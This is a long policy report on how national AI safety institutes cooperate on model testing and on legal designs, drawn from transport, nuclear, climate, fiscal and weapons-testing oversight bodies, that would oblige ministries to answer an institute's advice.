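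The network has no authority over its members. They decide for themselves whether to join an exercise, and they use their own staff and computers. At meetings they try to write down which testing practices they agree on and which questions remain open. They published one such account in February 2026, before a summit in India, and met again in Seoul in July. This suits countries that disagree about regulation, because they can agree on how many times to repeat a test without agreeing on what should happen to a model that fails it.

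In early 2025, Singapore's institute led a joint exercise that tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants tested two open models in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked them.

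The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied by language, so an institute that relied on it alone could wrongly conclude that a model was safe. The participants concluded that translators have to adapt prompts to local culture and that human reviewers need clearer instructions. A Kenyan ministry choosing a chatbot would learn more from a test like this than from scores on English tests.

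A later exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents that might leak data, commit fraud or attack computer systems. Australia's AI Safety Institute contributed to both exercises. The models in the language test were open, so nobody needed permission from a company or the US government to test them. That test improved the members' methods but didn't give any of them access to a closed model.

In July 2026, a month after the export restrictions, the UK institute and the US center published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it weaker at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models. British and American testers could evidently still work well together, at least on a model that neither government had a reason to keep from the other.

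### One member that can enforce

The EU AI Office can demand information from developers and have them fined, while most of the network's members only advise. This difference need not cause problems when members discuss methods. It could even help, because a company would find it harder to dismiss a test used by its European regulator if nine other governments had helped design it.

Confidential findings are harder to share. Suppose a company lends the UK institute an unreleased model and the testers find that it gives useful advice on making a weapon. If they share the result with the whole network, the AI Office might open an investigation because of it. The company could give British testers less access next time, even though the institute cannot punish anyone. Members therefore have a reason to share test methods widely but keep results on named, unreleased models to themselves.

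The AI Office cannot easily solve the access problem for the others either. It has to protect the trade secrets it obtains, so it cannot freely forward a developer's documents to Canada or Japan. Its powers also apply only to models on the European market, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, so the office probably had no basis for demanding it. According to Minval Politika, the European Commission could only say after the June restrictions that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

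### What Britain and Australia agreed

On 25 May 2026, less than three weeks before Lutnick's letter, Narayan and the Australian minister Andrew Charlton signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the two countries aim to share information on new AI capabilities and how best to test for them, do joint research and support the international network. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement could lead to staff exchanges between the institutes.

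Australia probably has more to gain at first. Its institute was still being set up when the ministers signed the agreement, and British testers could save it months of work by explaining which tests had failed and why. Britain gets a partner that works with Australia's signals intelligence agency and can study how AI affects people in another country.

Britain and Australia cannot give each other an American company's model without the company's permission. If Anthropic or the US government withheld a new model from both countries, British and Australian testers could compare notes on older models and prepare tests for the new one, but they could not run those tests. If only Britain had access, it could perhaps warn Australia of a danger in general terms, but it might not be free to share the details.

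Australia has therefore made its own arrangements with developers. Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* describes a memorandum that provides for joint safety evaluations and for Anthropic to share what it learns about its models' capabilities. The memorandum gives Australia the company's consent in principle but cannot bind the US government.

### Cooperation among middle powers

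In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Many countries had become interested in the UK institute's methods after it tested the first Mythos model, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI at the end of June.

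These countries could divide the work, with one specialising in biological risks and another in agents, for example. They are also large markets, and a company might hesitate to refuse all of them at once. But the plan would put pressure mainly on companies, which may not be free to agree. ARY News also reports that five American firms control about 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI, so the middle powers have few alternatives to offer. Kendall insisted that the cooperation should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, which limits how hard Britain would bargain.

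### National computing and models

A country could instead try to depend less on American technology. In July 2026 the House of Commons science committee argued that the recent US restrictions showed even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies. MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026) reports that the committee wanted a clear strategy on which capabilities Britain should have itself. The government was already putting £500 million directly into British AI firms and £1.1 billion into a plan for AI hardware for this purpose.

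More computing power would help the institute straight away, since it could run larger tests on open models without asking anyone's permission. A competitive British model would take far longer and cost far more. As a rough comparison, £1.6 billion is about $2.1 billion, while Anthropic alone was worth more than $900 billion by June. The United States can also restrict the advanced chips that British data centres need.

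National models offer more protection against losing access to a service than against missing a risk. Even if Britain built a successful model, the institute could not use it to find out how dangerous an American one is. Criminals and foreign spies can use whichever model is best for an attack, wherever it was built, and the institute would still want to test that model before they got hold of it.

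### Access by treaty or contract

Governments could also write access into an international agreement. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September for "a new multi-national treaty" on the safe development of superintelligence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Such a treaty could require each country to let its partners' institutes test a model within a fixed time and to explain any delay.

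The United States would have to sign such a treaty, and President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Treaties also commonly let governments make exceptions for national security, the reason the US government gave in June for its request to withhold models. Britain already had a more modest agreement. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, but the White House still asked companies to hold models back two years later.

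Britain buys AI for its public services, and it could refuse contracts to developers that did not give the institute early access to new models. Such a contract would need only the company's agreement. This approach might work well if a company were merely reluctant, but it would not help much if the US commerce secretary threatened the company with criminal penalties for sending the model abroad, because a British contract cannot release an American company from American law.

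## How other advisory bodies make ministries answer

No British or American law obliges a ministry to answer an AI institute's advice. In older fields, legislatures have set up advisers and testers that ministries find harder to ignore. The United States has the National Transportation Safety Board, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and Britain has the Climate Change Committee and the Office for Budget Responsibility. None of these five runs the ministry it advises or can make a minister accept its conclusions, but the law gives each some leverage over the ministry.

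### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and serious rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot write a safety rule or fine an airline. Those powers belong to the Department of Transportation and the agencies inside it, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

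Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the transportation secretary must answer each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation in writing within 90 days. The secretary can adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, but must give a timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for anything refused. The board publishes every recommendation and reply in a free online database. Each year the secretary also sends Congress a list of the airline recommendations the department has refused or not yet carried out, and explains any missed dates.

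The U.S. Department of Transportation's internal rule, *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026), shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires agencies to send the board regular updates on every open one. The board also grades the agencies' responses. One grade, listed on the *Aviation Recommendations* page of PHMSA, the agency that regulates hazardous cargo, is "Open Unacceptable Response", so a polite refusal leaves the recommendation open.

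The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt a little over 80 percent of its recommendations. This is weaker evidence for the 90-day rule than it looks, because the board itself judges what counts as adopted and the total includes recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and state governments, which the rule does not cover. Many of these recipients comply anyway, so the board's reputation and the memory of the accident probably explain much of the adoption rate.

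The best-known refusal concerns child seats on aircraft. After a 1989 crash at Sioux City, Iowa, killed a toddler who had no seat, the board recommended that every child have one with a proper restraint. The FAA refused, and in 2005 formally dropped the idea. It calculated that some families would drive rather than buy another ticket, and that more children would then die on the roads. The board disputed the estimate, but children under two can still fly on their parents' laps. The FAA may well have been right, and outsiders could check its calculation because it had to give its reasons.

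Other refusals look more like reluctance. The board wanted crash-resistant recorders to be mandatory on certain turbine aircraft, but Flying magazine reported that the FAA was not considering this and was polling operators about voluntary monitoring instead. The board also wanted a mandatory safety management programme for charter operators, while the FAA was offering a voluntary one. The FAA made that programme compulsory in 2024, which suggests that a refused recommendation can still be adopted later if it stays on the public record.

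The board can also take its case to Congress. For more than a decade it had recommended equipment, called ADS-B In, that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Congress then considered two bills, and the NTSB published a one-page table comparing them with its recommendation. The table showed that the ROTOR Act required the equipment in all the airspace the board had listed, while the ALERT Act required it in none.

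### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The US Department of Energy builds and dismantles nuclear warheads and regulates the safety of its own weapons plants. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to give the energy secretary independent advice in the secretary's role as "operator and regulator" of these sites, according to the board's *Enabling Legislation* (2016). The board is the closest precedent for a civilian AI tester that advises a defence ministry, because the ministry would also be approving its own systems.

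The board first sends the secretary a draft recommendation, and the secretary has 30 days to comment, according to PolicyRisk's *§2286d Board Recommendations*, a summary of the law. Emergencies and classified matters are exempt from this step. The board then votes on whether to change the draft, issue it as it stands or drop it, according to a guide from the U.S. Department of Energy. This lets the board drop a mistaken recommendation before anyone has to defend it in public.

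Once the board publishes a final recommendation, the secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it, and the board can allow up to 45 more. If the secretary accepts, the department must produce a plan to carry it out. If the secretary rejects any part, the board can repeat or revise its advice. The secretary must then make a final decision within 30 days, publish the reasons and report them to Congress. If the danger is imminent or severe, the board takes its recommendation to the president.

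The procedure can be slow, and a deadline helps less if the ministry can meet it with a noncommittal letter. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Report to Congress* (2021) contains the secretary's final decision on a 2020 recommendation about nuclear safety rules. In another case, the board had to press the department for a clear answer after asking it to fix safety problems at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* reported that the department had until late September to accept or reject the recommendation.

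Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations at least in part, though this may be partly because the board formally recommends only what the department is likely to accept. The board rarely makes formal recommendations, and it made none between November 2015 and February 2019. Much of its influence comes from ordinary letters, staff who work permanently at the main sites, and its power to demand reports. The secretary must comply with those demands but can reject the board's recommendations.

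The most serious dispute was about access. In May 2018 the department issued an order that let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations from the board and treated less hazardous facilities as outside the board's remit. In December 2019 Congress replaced the board's right to "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category the secretary had given a facility, according to notes to the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023). The board won only because Congress took its side, after a year and a half of arguing about documents.

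The board has other weaknesses. A president can stop it from voting by leaving seats empty, because the 2016 text of its law requires three of its five members for a quorum. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately suggested that the White House abolish the board.

### The Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set legally binding five-year limits on greenhouse gas emissions, called carbon budgets. It also created the Climate Change Committee to advise on the limits and report to parliament on progress each June. The government must publish a reply, normally by 15 October, but recent governments have taken longer. The reply to the July 2024 report came after a UN climate conference that November, and *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) is dated 29 October.

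The committee also checks what happened to its advice. In 2025 it made 43 priority recommendations to the UK government. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) scores them a year later:

| Score | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Good progress | 8 |
| Moderate progress | 13 |
| Some but insufficient progress | 17 |
| No progress | 4 |
| Too early to judge | 1 |

About half therefore did reasonably well. Ministers usually describe their record more generously. In 2023 the UK government claimed to be fully or partly acting on 85 percent of the committee's priority recommendations, mainly through commitments it had already made, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. In reply to the 2024 report, it said it was fully or partly acting on all 35.

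These figures cover different years and also measure different things. A ministry can truthfully say it is acting on a recommendation if it has announced a review, but the committee judges whether the action is enough. It had urged the government to make electricity cheaper relative to gas so that more people would buy heat pumps. The government took some charges off electricity bills, but changes in other costs outweighed this, and electricity became more expensive relative to gas over the year. The committee scored this as insufficient progress.

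The Climate Change Committee had less success when it asked for a comprehensive programme to stop heating public buildings with fossil fuels. The government instead let its main grant scheme for this work expire and did not replace it with an equivalent. The law allowed this because it requires a reply but leaves policy to ministers. The committee accepts that ministers may choose a different route if it cuts emissions by as much, but it complains that in many areas they rejected or neglected its advice and proposed no alternative.

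The duty sometimes produces an open disagreement that voters can judge. Holder reports in *'We have to be realistic'* that an earlier government responded to criticism of its progress by rejecting recommendations that would "force families to make costly and burdensome changes to their lifestyles".

The committee has more success with the limits. The government proposed the level the committee had advised for the seventh carbon budget, which covers 2038 to 2042. Campaign groups have also used the Act in court, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's climate plans were unlawful. Such cases depend on the binding limits, because a duty to reply to advice would have given the judges much less to enforce.

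### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts of Britain's economy and public finances. Chancellors, who run the Treasury, used to publish their own forecasts, and critics suspected them of making optimistic assumptions. George Osborne gave the job to the OBR in 2010, and a 2011 law made the office permanent.

The law gives the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) a right of access to all government information it reasonably needs, and it can require officials to explain what they hand over. A memorandum with the Treasury, the tax authority and the work and pensions ministry sets out who sends which figures and when. The chancellor normally gives at least ten weeks' notice of a Budget, and the OBR then revises its forecast in several rounds as ministers change their plans. The chancellor also needs the consent of a House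 of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair.

Every Budget since 2010 has come with a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the new chancellor, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without a forecast, in a statement that was formally not a Budget and that proved very expensive. The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day in office and offered to update it in time for the statement. Kwarteng did not take up the offer, and the law did not require him to.

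Investors sold the pound and British government bonds, and the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds to protect pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October. His successor cancelled most of the tax cuts, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned within the week.

The missing forecast was only part of the cause. Interest rates were rising in many countries, the government had just promised costly help with energy bills, and pension funds had borrowed in a way that forced them to sell bonds as prices fell. But investors expected an independent check, and its absence alarmed them. They could punish the government within hours, whereas a minister who ignores an AI institute faces no such threat.

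Parliament closed the gap with the Budget Responsibility Act of 2024. The Treasury must now ask the OBR for an assessment before it announces very large tax or spending measures, except in an emergency. If it does not ask, the OBR must tell the House of Commons committee and produce its own report as soon as it can. The chancellor still decides on the measures, but no longer has the option of doing so without a published assessment.

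The right to information has also failed once, unnoticed at the time, because an adviser cannot ask for a document it doesn't know exists. An OBR review in October 2024 found that the Treasury had not told the OBR about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets before the March 2024 Budget. In November 2025 the OBR made its own mistake with sensitive information by putting its forecast online before the chancellor had delivered the Budget, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned.

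### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over faulty weapons issued to troops, such as the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The armed services run most of the tests. The director approves the test plans, judges the results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

The law ties the director's work to a spending decision. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a major weapon cannot go beyond low-rate production, the small early batches, until the services have completed operational testing. The director then reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. According to the *2019 US Code* (2019), the Pentagon cannot make the final decision on full production until the defence committees in Congress have the report. The committees must get the same text as the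 secretary, who may attach comments but cannot edit it.

The Pentagon can approve full production even if the report is damning, and it can buy a great deal before making that decision. Testing of the F-35 fighter ran years late, and the Pentagon did not approve full production until March 2024. By then the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under "low-rate" contracts. Congress was entitled to see the report, but it came too late to affect most of those purchases.

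In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows how the number of authorised civilian posts changed:

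| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Members of Congress cite a higher starting figure of 126 posts from the same review. That figure must include some posts that the table leaves out. By either count, the office lost most of its civilian posts within weeks and had regained only a few by the start of 2026.

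The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more weapons, including types they did not understand. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in the 2025 financial year, although GAO found several contributing factors. Hegseth also ended a contract with a research institute that held the office's test data, and staff could not access the data for about two months. They had fewer secure rooms for classified work as well. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes the danger as weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

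The office also lost rank when Hegseth's order removed its senior civilian deputy posts. GAO had found that these deputies put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, a finding that Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers quoted in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A general may respond more slowly to a junior official than to a senior one, or not at all, even when both have the same legal authority.

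The services can buy weapons through a faster route that falls outside the office's formal mandate. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects using that route, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Staff feared that the services might choose it to avoid certain tests.

The office's acting director, Carroll Quade, gave a more positive account in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that it had kept its objectivity and independence while focusing on what the law requires. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. It did not identify a faulty weapon that went undetected because of the cuts, though one might not come to light for years. So far the evidence shows that the office has lost capacity and that the risk of missing such a fault is higher.

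Congress has struggled to repair the damage from the cuts. It required the office to report within 60 days on how they had affected testing, but the report had not arrived by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Another new law requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Lawmakers say the Pentagon is not complying.

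On 30 July 2026, the office's new director, Amy Henninger, then moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view to a restricted network, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine harmless facts into a detailed picture of weaknesses. That is possible, but the reports had been public for years and foreign governments had presumably kept copies. POGO, a watchdog group, reposted the reports and points out that the law requires a yearly report to Congress free of any restrictions on sharing.

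### The case for and against a duty to respond

A ministry that receives awkward advice will often find it easiest to do nothing, and without a deadline nobody can say when doing nothing became a refusal. If the ministry has a duty to respond by a set date, parliament and the press know when to ask for its answer, and an official has to make a decision and sign it.

Written reasons can also improve the advice. The NTSB examined an effect outside its usual subject because of the FAA's argument about families driving. The DNFSB's draft stage similarly lets the department point out a mistake before the board commits itself. An official who privately agrees with the adviser also has a better chance of winning the argument inside the ministry if colleagues must put their objections in writing.

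But ministries learn to write replies that satisfy the law and change nothing. The British government's claim to be acting on all 35 climate recommendations comes close to being such a reply. Each reply also takes staff time that might be better spent on the problem itself. An adviser that demands replies to everything will get careless ones, so it has to limit its demands to what matters.

Publishing an adviser's acceptance rate tempts it to look influential by recommending what the ministry already plans to do. Formal advice may also become rare, because a public rejection embarrasses both the adviser and the ministry.

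The strongest objection to relying on a duty to respond alone is what happened to the Pentagon's test office in 2025. The office kept its legal powers despite cuts, which Hegseth justified by distinguishing the duties the law required from those it did not. A ministry that has to answer an adviser may try to weaken it, and a budget is usually easier to change than a statute. A duty to respond should therefore come with some protection for the adviser's budget and staff.

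Nobody can measure precisely how much these duties achieve, because nobody knows what the ministries would have done without them. The NTSB and the Climate Change Committee, which are the stronger cases, both publish their own grades of what the ministry did after it replied. This grading takes few resources and makes an empty answer much less useful to the ministry, so a duty to respond probably achieves much less without it.

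### Which features suit AI

| Feature | Where it works | How well it suits AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reply by a deadline | NTSB, DNFSB | Well, if the deadline is short |
| Reasons in public | NTSB, DNFSB, Climate Change Committee | Well for most findings; secret ones need a separate version |
| Right to information | OBR, DNFSB | Well for government records; companies hold much of the rest |
| Report to the legislature | All five, in different forms | Well |
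| Report before a decision takes effect | Test office, OBR | Well for a purchase; less well for a model that keeps changing |
| Findings from accidents | NTSB | Poorly for harms that have not happened yet |
| Scores against a legal target | Climate Change Committee | Poorly, since no agreed measure of AI risk exists |

The main difficulty is speed. An airliner stays in service for decades, so an investigation that takes a year or two can still save many lives. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 less than three months after Mythos 5.1, so a reply within 90 days could concern a model that customers had already stopped using. The OBR is a better guide here than the NTSB. It can revise its forecast several times in ten weeks because the memorandum specifies in advance who must send it which information.

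A report before full production suits a weapon whose design is finished. Software keeps changing, so the test office, DOT&E, now wants to collect data throughout a system's life and to merge the separate rounds of testing by contractors, developers and operational testers. A report on an AI model before purchase would soon be out of date unless major updates led to a new one.

The NTSB also gets much of its authority from accidents. A crash leaves wreckage, recordings and a known number of dead, and few officials want to tell grieving families that a repair costs too much. AI institutes mostly warn of events that have not happened. The DNFSB also works to prevent a nuclear accident that has not happened, and it still gets answers. But its engineers can compare a building with written safety standards that the department has already accepted, whereas AI testers have few such standards.

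Access to information may be the most useful feature for AI safety institutes to copy. NTSB investigators can inspect and test aircraft parts and examine records, including electronic ones, at private companies as well as government agencies. Congress gave the board no control over what the FAA or an airline does with its advice, but it ensured that neither could withhold evidence from the board.

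## Designs for giving AI institutes more equal standing

A legislature that wants ministries to take an AI institute seriously can choose among six main designs. Some give the institute a role in decisions, while others only make it harder for a minister to punish the institute for its findings. A few are in use, but most exist only as bills and committee recommendations.

| Design | What the institute gains | What the ministry keeps | Nearest example |
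|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on a council of ministries | Early news of plans and a chance to comment | Every decision | Japan and France |
| Guaranteed budget and fixed-term head | Some protection from cuts and dismissal | Every decision | A US bill, in small part |
| Statutory footing | A purpose written into law | Every decision, and usually the choice of head | South Korea; US bills |
| Duty to respond | A written answer with reasons | The decision, once it has given reasons | None for an AI institute |
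| Concurrence | The ability to stop a deployment | An emergency override, if the law allows one | None for an AI institute |
| Power to delay a release | Control over when a company may launch | Decisions about its own use of AI | The EU AI Office, in part |

### Japan and France: a place among the ministries

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside the economy ministry's IT promotion agency and created a liaison council of ministries and agencies for it. The council's members include the Ministry of Defense, the National Police Agency, the foreign ministry, the Digital Agency and the National Security Secretariat, which supports the prime minister's security council.

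The council gives the institute a regular contact in each ministry that might buy a model. If the police plan to use a chatbot to summarise witness statements, the institute may hear of the plan in time to suggest a test. But ministries can use the same meetings to tell the institute what they want from it, and a defence official who hears a warning there can acknowledge it without acting on it. The defence ministry also published its own guidelines in June 2025 for AI in the equipment it develops, and it runs the reviews under them itself.

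In 2025, Japan's AI Promotion Act created a headquarters to draw up the national AI plan. The prime minister chairs it, and all cabinet ministers are members. Japan's AI Safety Institute has no seat, so its views reach the headquarters only through ministers and the officials who prepare the meetings.

France announced INESIA in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of government data scientists who study online platforms. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security steer it. The General Secretariat works for the prime minister and prepares the meetings of the defence council, which the president chairs.

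This puts French testers unusually close to decisions on national security. ANSSI is part of the secretariat, so its findings can reach the defence council's papers without passing through a commerce ministry. However, each of the four bodies keeps its own budget and superiors, so INESIA can hardly object as an institution when one of those superiors disagrees. The four bodies do not include AMIAD, the AI agency that the armed forces ministry has had since 2024.

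A bill in the US House of Representatives would make this kind of access a legal right. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026 with three other Republicans and the Democrat Valerie Foushee, as recorded in U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the US center's director "shall be included in any interagency process" on AI policy that the president's executive office convenes. The director could also send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

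Under such a law, the White House would have found it harder to leave the center out of the Super Intelligence Force. It might still have argued that Gold Eagle, which handles reports of software flaws, was not about AI policy. The bill also does not define inclusion, so officials could send the director the agenda an hour before a meeting or settle the matter beforehand in a smaller group.

### Money and a fixed term

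A guaranteed budget and a fixed term for the head matter because an adviser who could lose their job, or half their staff, may decide to keep quiet. Neither gives the institute a larger formal role in any decision.

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the US center from financial year 2027 to 2032, twice its present budget. Congress decides the actual sum in separate spending laws and can choose a lower one. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money for the center but did not want the sum to endanger the bill.

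The whole provision would expire five years after it became law. If the president signed it in December 2026, the center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, about three months into the last financial year for which the bill authorises money.

The commerce secretary could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. That would help the center compete with AI companies for staff. Obernolte also proposed removing the limit of 15, but withdrew that amendment too.

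The bill gives the director less protection. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director. The bill sets no fixed term and lists no grounds for removal, so a White House could still remove another director within four days.

Congress could instead give the director a five-year term and allow dismissal only for neglect or misconduct. Courts might not uphold that. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who held a great deal of executive power alone. A director who only tests and advises would have a better case, but the outcome is hard to predict. A more modest rule would let the government dismiss the director at any time, provided it sent Congress the reasons in writing. Under that rule, the government would have had to put on record whether Commerce or the White House removed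 Collin Burns in April, and why.

### South Korea names its institute in law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety research institute but does not require it. A minister who lost interest could stop staffing the institute without any change to the law.

The Act still helps the institute. A new minister cannot change its legal purpose by press release, as British and American ministers did in 2025, and its managers can cite the Act when they ask for money.

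The minister holds the powers over companies. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life and report the results to the ministry. The minister can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. The institute's tests may supply the evidence, but the minister decides whether to act on it. The Act also exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, so it gives the institute no role in deciding whether the Korean armed forces should adopt a model.

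### The American bills

Efforts to give the US center a similar basis began before it took its present name. In 2024, Obernolte and others tried to establish and fund the original institute through a spending bill. In early 2025, Brookings urged Congress to authorise the institute permanently, staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts and keep testing voluntary.

Two bills from 2026 follow that approach. In February the senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), it would authorise the center to promote voluntary standards and create places to test AI with the national laboratories. H.R. 9363 goes into more detail. It would have the center:

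- evaluate American models, under voluntary agreements and in classified facilities where necessary, as well as models from foreign adversaries;
- assess whether companies are adopting its standards and what prevents them;
- compare American progress in AI with that of rival countries.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June. Members from both parties could support it partly because it avoids the hardest question by giving the director no power to regulate or enforce. The committee added work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research.

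The bill would let the director release evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". If already law, that provision would have strengthened the center's position in June, when White House officials told it to stop publishing. It would not have settled the matter, because a director who can be dismissed without a reason would hesitate to defy the White House. Material that a company provides would stay confidential unless the company agreed to its release.

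The rule would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information a company gives the center to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would then have less reason to fear a test. But if a developer gave the center documents that revealed a serious danger, the rule might prevent officials from using them to restrict the model. It is less clear whether the rule also covers what the center discovers through its own tests.

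H.R. 9363 began as part of the Great American AI Act, a much broader 269-page draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. The draft combined a legal basis for the center with safety rules for developers. It would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. FedScoop reported that the draft proposed $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029.

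The two sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because eight committees had jurisdiction over it, and none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Obernolte calling this "a frustratingly slow process" and reports that the sponsors might recombine the bills for a vote in December. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The newspaper gave the center's share as $100 million a year, so the legislation may again include the larger sum.

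Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on a stricter version of the developers' safety rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The proposal to give the center a legal basis has support in both parties and could survive the change, but Trump would still have to sign it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain under divided government.

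### Britain's missing bill

Britain's technology department once planned a bill that would have turned the country's AI institute into an arm's-length body and made companies' voluntary safety promises legally binding, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. An arm's-length body has its own management and some independence from ministers, though they still set its aims and fund it. The bill never appeared, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September 2026 that there was no sign of it under Andy Burnham either.

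UK ministers' answers about statutory powers for the institute have changed more in tone than in content. When asked about such powers in Parliament in July 2025, the government said that expert regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Kanishka Narayan repeated this in April 2026, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, when a member asked about compulsory safety assessments. He said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions, and that its findings had led companies to change models before deployment. By October, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", as ITPro reported, but he did not say that the institute needed a new power.

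*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten weaknesses in Britain's protections, including the lack of any legal right to see a model or power to stop one. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when Britain's AI institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

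The House of Commons select committee proposed a separate regulator instead of giving the institute the powers it lacks. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

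Under this division, the institute's researchers could keep working with developers without having to prepare court cases, and voters could hold ministers responsible for the limits. But the regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and the institute already competes with rich companies for them. A regulator without its own experts would depend on the institute so heavily that companies might see little difference between the two.

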